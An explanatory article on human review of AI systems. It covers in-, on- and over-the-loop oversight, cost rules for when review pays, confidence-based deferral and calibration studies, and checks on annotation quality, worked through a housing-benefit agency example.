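# Human Review of AI Data and Outputs, and the Risks of Full Autonomy

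## What human review of AI is and where it takes place

Human review of AI means that people check the data artificial intelligence systems learn from, the answers those systems give and the actions they take. Examples include an annotator correcting a wrong caption on a training photograph, a radiologist reading a scan after software has flagged it, and an official reopening a file because somebody complained about an automated refusal. A related term, human oversight, usually refers to supervising a system already in use, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

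*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a demanding test, because an organisation can truthfully report that a human looked at every case even if the reviewer (the person assigned to do the checking) simply approved everything. Effective oversight therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer looks at, whether the system waits for an answer, and what the reviewer can compare the output with.

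### From the first records to the last complaint

Suppose a public agency wants a model, a program that learns patterns from examples, to decide claims for housing benefit. It starts by collecting application forms, income records and caseworkers' decisions from old claims. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes data collection as making choices about how to sample, label and link data, or implicitly accepting choices that somebody made earlier. The accepted choices are easy to miss. If two rural offices never digitised their files, the model will learn very little about rural claimants. A person who knows the offices could quickly spot the problem, but few such people get the chance because a small group typically decides alone how to gather and select the data, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out.

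The next thing to check is the label on each example, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce, such as "eligible" or "not eligible". The agency's labels are past caseworkers' decisions, including their mistakes. A reviewer can pull a few hundred files, decide each claim again from the documents, and see how often the label is wrong.

People can inspect less during training itself. The program adjusts a very large number of internal values until its answers match the labels, and nobody can find the error by reading through those values. People still choose which facts the model may use. They also take part directly in training the language models behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences steer further training. In a variant of this method, an AI system supplies the preferences, which removes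 one point where a person would have reviewed the answers.

Then the agency tests the model on claims held back from training. A person can check the score and the test questions, above all whether the answer key is correct and whether any test claims slipped into the training data. Somebody also has to decide what score is good enough. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues for agreeing on this collectively at the start of development, which seems right, since a team that has already seen the score will be tempted to accept it.

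Once the model is in use, a person can check its outputs and, separately, its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes four steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For a benefits claim, the model might predict that the claimant is probably over the income limit and recommend refusal. The refusal becomes a decision when the agency adopts it, and it is executed when the payment is withheld. A person could review the case between any two of these steps. Execution matters more with AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of steps with software tools, because an agent may go from prediction to execution in seconds.

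The last check is a complaint from a claimant. It comes late, but it brings in evidence that nobody inside the agency had, such as a payslip missing from the file. Complaints are more likely to reveal wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, because people whom the agency wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

Real projects have more stages than this. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen, from defining the problem to decommissioning. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) describes development as a cycle in which teams keep revising data, models and tests based on earlier results. Decisions made one year can become training data the next. An autonomous pipeline is one in which the steps run automatically and their results take effect, or become new data,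 without a human check in between.

### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role once a system is running, and a bank transfer shows how they differ. The bank receives an order to pay £9,000 from a customer's account to someone that account has never paid before. The bank's model gives the payment an acceptable fraud score.

With a human in the loop, the system holds a payment until a clerk releases it, even if the clerk is away.

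With a human on the loop, the payment goes out after twenty minutes unless an analyst monitoring alerts stops it, so it goes out even if the analyst is away.

With a human over the loop, nobody reviews this £9,000 payment. In January a manager decided that the model could release payments of up to £10,000. She reads a monthly summary of fraud losses and blocked payments and may lower the limit in February, but the model will already have sent the £9,000.

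*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper calls the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. If the reviewer does nothing, a gate blocks the decision, while a switch lets it take effect. An influential scale of automation nonetheless puts the two on adjacent levels (the computer acts if the human approves; the computer allows a short time for a veto), which suggests that the second is only slightly more automated. By the paper's definition, a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if that person is bored or hurried, so readers can infer very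 little from the label about the quality of the check.

The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats it as the same thing as "on the loop" in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. Darapaneni and colleagues separate the two, and say the person over the loop sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Baum and Laux do not use the phrase, but they count both parts of that job, setting limits in advance and reviewing periodically afterwards, as special forms of being on the loop. Their analysis still gives a good reason for a separate name, because neither part can change the individual decision. An analyst on the loop can still save this customer's £9,000, while the manager over the loop can only protect later customers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says periodic review is likely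 to become more common as systems grow more autonomous, because it scales better than watching each case.

Baum and Laux distinguish the arrangements only by whether a person can act before the output takes effect, because elapsed time does not reliably show which one is in place. If the bank held all payments until a Friday review, the reviewer could still step in before any money moved.

Anyone who says a person is "in the loop" has to specify which loop. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, uses the example of an air-to-air missile from 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and decides to fire. The missile then flies to the area, finds the target with its own radar and works out the interception. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, if a bank clerk must approve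 every payment that a model flags as suspicious, the clerk is in the loop for those payments, but nobody is in the loop for the thousands that the model does not flag, including the frauds it misses.

### Approval is not validation

Validation means checking data or an output against evidence that does not come from the system that produced it. The clerk approves the £9,000 payment by releasing it, but she validates it only if she first checks it against such evidence, for example by ringing the customer on a number the bank already held and asking about the payee. If she just reads the model's fraud score and its explanation of the score before clicking "release", she has approved the payment without validating it, because her evidence came from the model she was supposed to be checking.

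(Engineers also say "validation" for testing a model on held-back data. That is validation in the strict sense only if the answers in the test came from somewhere other than the model or its relatives.)

Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system against a benchmark, which Gaube and colleagues say may be a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. For example, an analyst who notices that blocked payments have doubled since Tuesday is monitoring, and she may have learned that something is wrong without identifying any individual error.

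An audit is a planned examination of records, usually after the event and often on a sample. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that internal auditors have full access but no independence, while external auditors are independent but lack that access. In an appeal, the person affected asks someone with the power to change the outcome to look at a single case again.

An organisation can have one form of human review without the others, so the phrase "a human reviews it" doesn't specify which forms are in place. A bank's staff may approve every payment but audit none, or watch the dashboards closely but give customers no way to contest a block.

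### Three traditions in one phrase

Part of the confusion over "human in the loop" comes from the term's history. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces it to American control engineering of the 1950s, particularly the problem of aiming missiles. The loop was a control loop, in which a device measures and corrects an error, and the human was one of its parts. Engineers wanted the operator's task to be as mathematically simple as possible, no more complex than the work of an amplifier. They treated monitoring the machine for safety as a separate role. Research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants developed around similar questions, with an operator who has to notice trouble and take over.

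In the weapons debate, the terms are used differently, to describe who authorises the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that can deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that operate under a human who can override them (on the loop), and those that deliver force with no human involvement (out of the loop). The report also classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous in effect because the supervision was so limited.

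According to Anderson and Fort, the field of machine learning adopted the phrase "human in the loop" in the early 1990s to describe people who train an algorithm. An annotator paid to label pictures is a human in the loop in this sense, but has no authority to stop anything.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that all three lines now meet in the ordinary user of an AI agent, who must prevent unintended harm, authorise consequential actions and, by clicking, supply data for further training. Anderson and Fort's table lists eleven meanings of "human in the loop", one of which is simply being involved in any way. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that people increasingly use the phrase to imply safety, much as "green" came to imply care for the environment.

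This vagueness also affects statistics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, 73% of tool calls (the steps in which an agent uses a piece of software) appeared to have a human in the loop. The figure indicates how often a person was present, but not how many mistakes those people stopped.

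### Counting what a reviewer catches

Counting mistakes requires ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the system under review. For a benefit claim, this might be the finding of an experienced panel that has the full documents, the rules and enough time. Ground truth is harder to obtain for other outputs, and Mitchell and colleagues note that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer.

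Two rates measure a reviewer's accuracy when the correct answers are known. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Either rate alone is misleading, since a reviewer who rejects every output has a perfect catch rate.

Suppose the housing-benefit agency now uses its model to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision and overturn 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real agency. Assume also that each claim has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong decision corrects it and overturning a right one makes it wrong.

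| The model's decision | Reviewer lets it stand | Reviewer overturns it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 9,430 | 570 | 10,000 |

The agency would make 200 mistakes a month without review, but it makes 610 with review because the reviewers miss 120 of the original mistakes and introduce 490 new ones. The reviewers approve 95% of the correct decisions, but there are 49 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so a small false alarm rate produces a large number of false alarms.

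A count of mistakes is a crude measure, because refusing a family its rent money does more damage than paying somebody a month too long. If the 80 corrections mostly reversed wrongful refusals and the 490 new errors were mostly overpayments, the agency might reasonably keep its reviewers. But it would need ground truth to find out. Its ordinary records would show only that reviewers overturned 570 decisions in a month, and a manager could easily take that number as proof that the review was working.

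## When human review is necessary

Human review can be justified on two grounds. The first is that it prevents more harm than it causes. The housing-benefit agency's reviewers may be worth keeping if they meet this test, even though they add more mistakes than they remove. The second is legitimacy. Some lawyers and philosophers think a person is entitled to have certain decisions made by someone accountable for them, even if a machine would decide more accurately. A review can succeed on one ground and fail on the other, so an organisation should know which one it is relying on.

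### Review as a way to reduce errors

At the housing-benefit agency, the model decides a claim wrongly with probability p, and a wrong decision that nobody catches causes a loss of L. Without review, the expected loss per claim is p·L.

With review, the agency pays c for the reviewer's time. The reviewer catches a share d of wrong decisions and misses the rest, which leaves an expected loss of p·(1 − d)·L. The reviewer also overturns a share a of the right decisions, at a cost of M each, which adds (1 − p)·a·M. Review pays when these three amounts come to less than p·L, which simplifies to:

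p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·M

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the price of the review plus the damage from overturning correct decisions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a benefit claim |
|---|---|---:|
| p | chance that the model's decision is wrong | 0.02 |
| d | catch rate | 0.40 |
| L | loss from an uncaught error | $5,000 |
| c | cost of one review | $12 |
| a | false alarm rate | 0.05 |
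| M | cost of overturning a right decision | $200 |

With these invented figures, review prevents 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40 of loss per claim and costs $12 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $200 = $21.80. The agency saves $18.20 per claim, or $182,000 a month over 10,000 claims, even though its reviewers triple the number of mistakes.

If the catch rate is 15% instead of 40%, the gain falls to $15 and the agency loses $6.80 on every claim. The break-even catch rate is just under 22%, so an agency that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether review saves money.

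*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads figures from statements and invoices, derives a similar rule. It recommends review when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the output is right and r is the chance that it is wrong after review. It charges the same loss L for every mistake, whether the reviewer missed it or introduced it. The agency's error rate after review is 6.1%, so the formula recommends review only if the model is right less than about 93.7% of the time. The model is right 98% of the time, so under this formula the agency should stop reviewing. The two rules disagree only because this one prices a wrongly overturned decision at $5,000 instead of $200. Under the agency's own rule, review costs more than it saves once M, the loss from a wrongly overturned decision, passes about $570.

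L is also easy to get wrong because much of the loss falls on other people. If the agency counts the $500 it spends handling a later complaint but not the family's unpaid rent, the gain from review comes to $4 per claim and the reviewers look like a waste of money.

A manager can't safely cut checking time and assume that no more defects will get through. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), over-trusting the drafter saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes downstream because more defects got through. These minutes were units named in a prompt, not measured times, and each defect counted as 600 minutes. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a defect took less than about 95 minutes to fix.

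### What changes the terms

The figure for L holds only if errors are never corrected. If the typical mistake is a $5,000 overpayment and the agency later recovers 80% of it, L drops to $1,000 and the gain from review to $8, so it is cheaper to pay first and correct later. If the mistake leads to an eviction, little can be recovered, and review has to come before the decision takes effect.

People can easily overestimate how much of an AI agent's work they will be able to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to the point before the fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are approximate because a language model did the annotation. Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't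 bring back money it has already sent, and the paper cites work in which restored agents could issue the same payment twice.

Unfamiliar inputs raise p. The agency's 2% error rate is an average, and the model saw very few rural claims in training. If it gets 10% of rural claims wrong, reviewing one prevents $200 of loss on average and costs about $21. An ordinary test may not reveal the higher error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that randomly splitting pages between training and testing can put pages from the same statement on both sides and make the software look better than it is. It recommends separate scores for familiar and unseen document templates. Reviewers may also struggle with unfamiliar cases, which would lower d.

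Without ground truth, the agency can only estimate ranges for p, d and a. If it knows only that the catch rate is between 15% and 40%, review might lose as much as $6.80 a claim or save as much as $18.20. Asking two experts to decide the same cases helps, but the agency then has to work out why they disagree. One of them may have made a mistake, the evidence may be ambiguous, the categories may be badly defined, or the documents may be inconsistent. When a case has no single right answer, a reviewer who overturns the model is replacing one judgement with another, so there is no error to count in the cost rule.

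An agency also needs ground truth to justify dropping review. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. A sample of 100 claims with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. With the agency's figures, review is no longer worthwhile when p falls below about 1.1%, so the agency would need roughly 275 error-free claims to justify stopping. For a limit of one error in a thousand, it would need about 2,995. Errors tend to occur together in claims from the same office or landlord, so the agency would need a larger sample of those.

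The rule also treats errors as independent, but an agent may build its next action on a previous mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues model this by having the expected harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. For an agent whose basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, simply comparing the two favors reviewing nothing. In their worked example with spreading errors, total cost is lowest when about 22% of actions are reviewed. Their model optimistically assumes that a reviewed action does no harm.

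### Decisions that someone must answer for

A woman whose benefit has stopped may accept that the model is usually right but still object that nobody at the agency considered her case. The cost rule does not account for this objection.

The argument for requiring a human decision has three premises. The first is that a state exercises power over people when it takes away their income or liberty. The second is that anyone subject to such power is entitled not only to a correct result but also to a decision-maker who has weighed their circumstances against the rules, can give them the reasons, and takes responsibility for those reasons. The third is that a machine can't be that decision-maker, however accurate it is. If all three premises are true, a person has to make the decision.

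The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends it by pointing out that we often care how a decision was made as well as what it was. For example, people have reason to choose their own life partner even if a government data analyst would choose a better one. He thinks the formal and procedural requirements of the rule of law, such as that official decisions match the law, are mainly ways of respecting people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A system that produces lawful results without being guided by legal reasons may fall short of that respect.

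Eugene Volokh, one of the legal scholars Tasioulas answers, thinks it is enough for a machine's opinions to persuade readers who expect them to be consistent with the law. Cass Sunstein adds that human judgement can be arbitrary. He cites a study of randomly assigned American asylum applications in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Being heard by a human is little comfort to an applicant assigned to the first judge. Tasioulas himself thinks the procedural values of explainability, answerability and reciprocity matter, but that they don't by themselves show that AI should never replace a judge.

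Reciprocity bears on the third premise. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that people should be judged by someone who could one day be in their place, which it calls role-reversibility. Unlike a juror, a machine could not be a defendant, so the paper suggests, half seriously, that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that this reason holds even if machines become better by every utilitarian measure, because role-reversibility makes mercy possible and nobody can automate mercy. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways.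 The original argument fits juries, its main example, much better than government offices, where a caseworker with a secure salary is not very likely to need housing benefit herself.

The most direct objection to this argument is that human review can make decisions worse. If the agency's reviewers leave another 410 people a month with the wrong answer, an official who can explain it to them is poor compensation. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a machine-learning tool in 2018 that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions and found far fewer of them. Huq examines four possible justifications for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and the individual's interest in taking part, and finds that none supports a general right. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated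 machine decision instead. In a keynote address, *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Sales (2023) argues that more accurate and consistent decisions can themselves promote the rule of law.

This objection seems right wherever the machine's measured error rate is lower than the human's. It is much weaker where there is no agreed right answer, because nobody can show that the human decision is worse. Huq accepts a limit of this kind, since he would keep machines away from decisions involving morally charged judgements.

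Answerability may not require a person to make the initial decision. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a complete ban on machines for some kinds of decision. A right to contest keeps the machine's accuracy for people who are content with the result, but it doesn't help someone too ill or too intimidated to complain. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, however, Adam-Prassl (2026) says that the right in European data protection law has "failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency through more than a human in the loop.

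So an agency could reasonably keep reviewers who catch only 15% of errors. It would be paying $6.80 a claim to have someone who can answer for the decision, and it would have to make sure the reviewer is able to do that.

### Letting the system defer the hard cases

Most organisations can use selective review, in which the system handles cases where its confidence score is high and defers the rest to a person. The cost rule suggests a threshold. If the agency's other figures stay the same, review is worth its cost whenever the chance of error is above about 1.1%, so the agency should defer any claim with a confidence score below 98.9%.

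Confidence scores can determine which outputs need human review only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. For example, 90% of claims scored at 90% should be correct. The score must also apply to the whole decision. If a claim depends on ten facts and the system is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%, assuming the errors are independent.

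Calibration is different from ranking, which is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A model that scores every claim at 98% and is right on 98% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which claims to defer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found roughly the reverse when they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each. The estimates were far too high, but more often than not, the model had given higher estimates to the problems it resolved than to those it didn't. A team could still use such scores if it chose the cut-off by testing rather than by taking the percentages literally.

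A fixed cut-off ignores whether the reviewer would do any better. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right on two claims. One turns on a handwritten tenancy agreement, which the reviewer reads correctly 95% of the time. The other turns on who really lives in a flat, which the reviewer gets right 68% of the time. With a $5,000 loss for any error and a $12 fee for review, deferring the first claim cuts the expected cost from $1,500 to $262, while deferring the second raises it from $1,500 to $1,612. A method called learning to defer trains the system to tell such cases apart:

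1. The developers collect past cases with the correct answer and the human expert's own answer to each.
2. They set a cost for a wrong answer from the model, a cost for a wrong answer from the expert, and a fee for consulting the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes such a fee for each expert.
3. They train a router, a program that estimates which option has the lowest expected cost for each case. In a single-stage design they train the model and the deferral rule together. In a two-stage design, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains, the model already exists and they train only the rule for deferring.
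4. Training can't minimise the true cost directly, because the cost jumps whenever a case switches from one option to the other. The developers use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. The surrogate must be consistent, meaning that driving it to its minimum also drives the true cost to its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied one for problems with more than two possible answers.
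5. In use, the router sends each new case to the model or to the expert, and the developers check the results on cases that played no part in training.

The expert's past answers have to resemble future ones. If the agency trains its router on answers from an experienced caseworker and then sends the deferred claims to temporary staff, the estimates in step 3 will be wrong.

### Confident mistakes

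Selective review cannot catch an error that the system never defers. If 150 of the agency's 200 monthly errors had scores above the cut-off, even a perfect reviewer would catch no more than 50.

These errors are hard to remove because the confidence score usually comes from the same process as the answer. If the model mistakes a weekly payslip for a monthly one, it can do the rest of the income calculation correctly and report high confidence in the wrong result. A learned router can do better if its training cases included similar errors with the correct answers, but it has little basis for catching a new kind of mistake.

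*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If low confidence triggered human review, reviewers would therefore receive too many easy cases and too few hard ones. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

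In a chart-reading test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. This was one small test by one company author, with 102 scored answers per model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in which models had to work out an author's age, stated confidence differed mostly by model, and for five of the six models it either was unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

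The effect on staffing can be large. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the data company Scale AI, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned a verdict and a confidence score. The team used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off below which a human would review the verdict, then tested it unchanged on the other half. To qualify, the system and its reviewer together had to reach at least 76% reliability at the lower end of the statistical estimate.

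GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its scores were better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher score about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and ranking quality were almost unrelated.

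No clinician reviewed any of these cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly. They report that GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers resolved at least 80.5% correctly, and Sonnet 5 if they resolved at least 67.7%. Deferred cases are likely to be harder than average, so reviewers might not reach either figure.

The exact gap between the two systems should also be treated with some caution, because a system can only use cut-offs that fall between the scores it actually gives. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different scores and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax M3, yet needed 61.9% review against 33.9%, because its nearest usable cut-off was stricter than the target required. The broader finding that a benchmark score is a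 poor estimate of how many reviewers a system will need seems more reliable than the ten-point difference.

### Four cases

Neither preventing losses nor legitimacy justifies having a person review every message a spam filter sorts. Suppose the filter misjudges 1% of messages, a reviewer would catch 90% of those mistakes, and the average mistake costs the recipient $2. Review would then save 1.8 cents per message, which is less than ten seconds of a reviewer's time would cost. Recipients can also undo most mistakes by checking the spam folder. The legitimacy argument adds very little here, and paying strangers to read people's mail would raise a new objection about privacy.

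An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose is a harder case because one bad dose can kill. Even so, the severity of an error doesn't by itself justify having a person approve every dose. A pump that adjusts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many while the patient is asleep, and a missed approval could mean missed insulin. Waiting for approval adds to c and may do more harm than the errors it prevents. It makes more sense for a doctor and patient to set dose limits in advance, for an alarm to call someone when readings look wrong, and for the patient to check the sensor against a separate blood test. To be legitimate, this arrangement needs the patient's informed agreement, but not their approval of each dose.

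A cancer diagnosis usually leaves time for human review. Suppose the error, catch and false alarm rates are the same as the agency's, an uncaught error costs $100,000, a review costs $50 and a wrongly overturned result costs $2,000. Review then prevents $800 of expected loss at an expected cost of $148, and it would still be worth the money if the reviewer caught only 8% of errors. This makes a strong case for review to reduce errors, unless reviewers make the readings worse. The legitimacy ground applies more to the choice of treatment than to reading the scan, where most patients would presumably want whoever or whatever is most accurate. The choice of treatment belongs to the patient, and she needs someone who can explain the options and answer her questions.

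Both grounds apply when the state ends a benefit. A claimant who wrongly loses her income may lose her home, so suppose L is $20,000 and wrongly continuing a payment costs $800. Even a reviewer with a 15% catch rate then prevents $60 of loss at a cost of $51.20. The demand for an answerable person is also strongest here, because the state is using its power against someone who may have no other income. A person should therefore review the decision before the payment stops.

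*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, in which an AI tool drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and evidence, and a human referee signs or revises it. The aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagrees with the draft, the department investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is easier. In five minutes, a referee would have trouble finding a mistake in the evidence or explaining the decision to someone who has just lost her income.

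## Checking training data and test sets

The housing-benefit agency's cost rule uses a model error rate of 2%. The agency can only have measured this by comparing the model's decisions with an answer key written by people. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that disagrees with the key on 2% of claims could be wrong on anywhere from 1% to 5% of them. At 1%, on the agency's own figures, review would no longer be worth the money.

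Mistakes in training labels are often less serious than mistakes in test labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cite earlier research that concluded that training label errors are not a major concern, because models can learn well despite them. This is more plausible for scattered mistakes than for systematic ones. If past caseworkers routinely misread one type of tenancy agreement, the model will learn to misread it too. In a test set, even scattered mistakes can distort the score, because each wrong label can cause a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked right.

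### How annotators arrive at a label

Annotators, the people who assign labels to data, work from written guidelines. Suppose the agency wants to label which past claimants lived alone, and one claimant has a son who comes home from university every summer. If the guidelines don't mention students, two careful annotators can read the same file and give different labels. Good guidelines define the labels, show how to label borderline cases and let annotators mark a case as undecidable.

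OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can repair software. Each problem comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the code and a description of the fault, and must write a fix that passes automatic tests the system can't see. OpenAI had the problems screened because it suspected that some were impossible.

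Under the guidelines, developers gave each problem two grades from 0 to 3, one for how vague the description was and one for how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. A grade of 2 or 3 meant that the problem should be removed. Before the screening began, OpenAI's engineers carefully graded 50 problems, and every developer had to pass an onboarding test based on those grades. Three developers then graded each problem separately.

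A project also needs a rule for combining the labels. Majority vote is the simplest. In adjudication, a more senior person reviews the evidence and the conflicting labels, decides, and ideally corrects the guidelines so that the same dispute doesn't recur. OpenAI instead kept the most severe of the three grades, so a single objection removed a problem. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of good problems, independently of the others, this rule would remove 27% of the good ones. OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident in the remaining problems. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

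Test questions with known answers are good for catching annotators who aren't reading, but they can be too easy to show who handles difficult cases well. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with help from language models, took its four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. An agency that wanted to know which annotators could decide disputed tenancies would have to test them on some, using answers that a panel had worked out from the documents.

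Poor vetting of workers is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and models can tell a singular "they" from a plural one, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). All 41 still had to be paid, which raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and got 80.8% right, more than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

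### When agreement misleads

When several people have labelled the same items, the obvious check is how often they agree. Suppose two annotators review the same 100 of the agency's old labels for mistakes. Each marks five as bad, and they never mark the same one.

| | Second annotator: bad | Second annotator: fine |
|---|---:|---:|
| First annotator: bad | 0 | 5 |
| First annotator: fine | 5 | 90 |

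They agree on 90% of the labels, which sounds reassuring until one notices that they don't agree on a single bad one. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator had placed the same number of marks at random. Both would say "fine" by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 of the labels and "bad" on 0.05 × 0.05, so p_e is 0.905 and κ is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these two agreed slightly less often than they would by chance. If three of their five marks had been on the same labels, they would have agreed on 96% of the labels and kappa would have been about 0.58.

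Kappa still doesn't show who was right. If all ten marked labels are bad, each annotator caught at most half of the bad ones. If all ten are fine, every mark was a false alarm. Kappa is the same in both cases, so the agency has to check the labels against the documents to find out which is true. A high kappa doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since two annotators who follow the same faulty guideline can agree perfectly.

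### Estimating who is reliable

Majority vote gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and the true labels together, without an answer key. It needs two sets of quantities. One is the share π_k of items whose true label is k. The other is an error table for each annotator a, in which e_a(k, l) is the chance that the annotator writes l when the truth is k. The calculation then goes round in a circle:

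1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, usually from the votes.
2. Treat these guesses as correct for the moment, and use them to estimate every π_k and every error table.
3. For each item, recalculate the probability of each possible true label k. It is proportional to π_k multiplied by e_a(k, l) for every annotator, where l is the label that this annotator actually wrote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

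Suppose Ana labels 95% of claims correctly, Ben and Carl each label 60% correctly, and half of all claims are eligible. Ana marks a claim "not eligible", while Ben and Carl mark it "eligible". A majority vote would label it eligible. The Dawid–Skene calculation gives "not eligible" a weight of 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and "eligible" a weight of 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the claim is about 89% likely to be ineligible. This result depends a lot on the base rate. If only 10% of claims were ineligible, the same three labels would put the probability of ineligibility just under one half.

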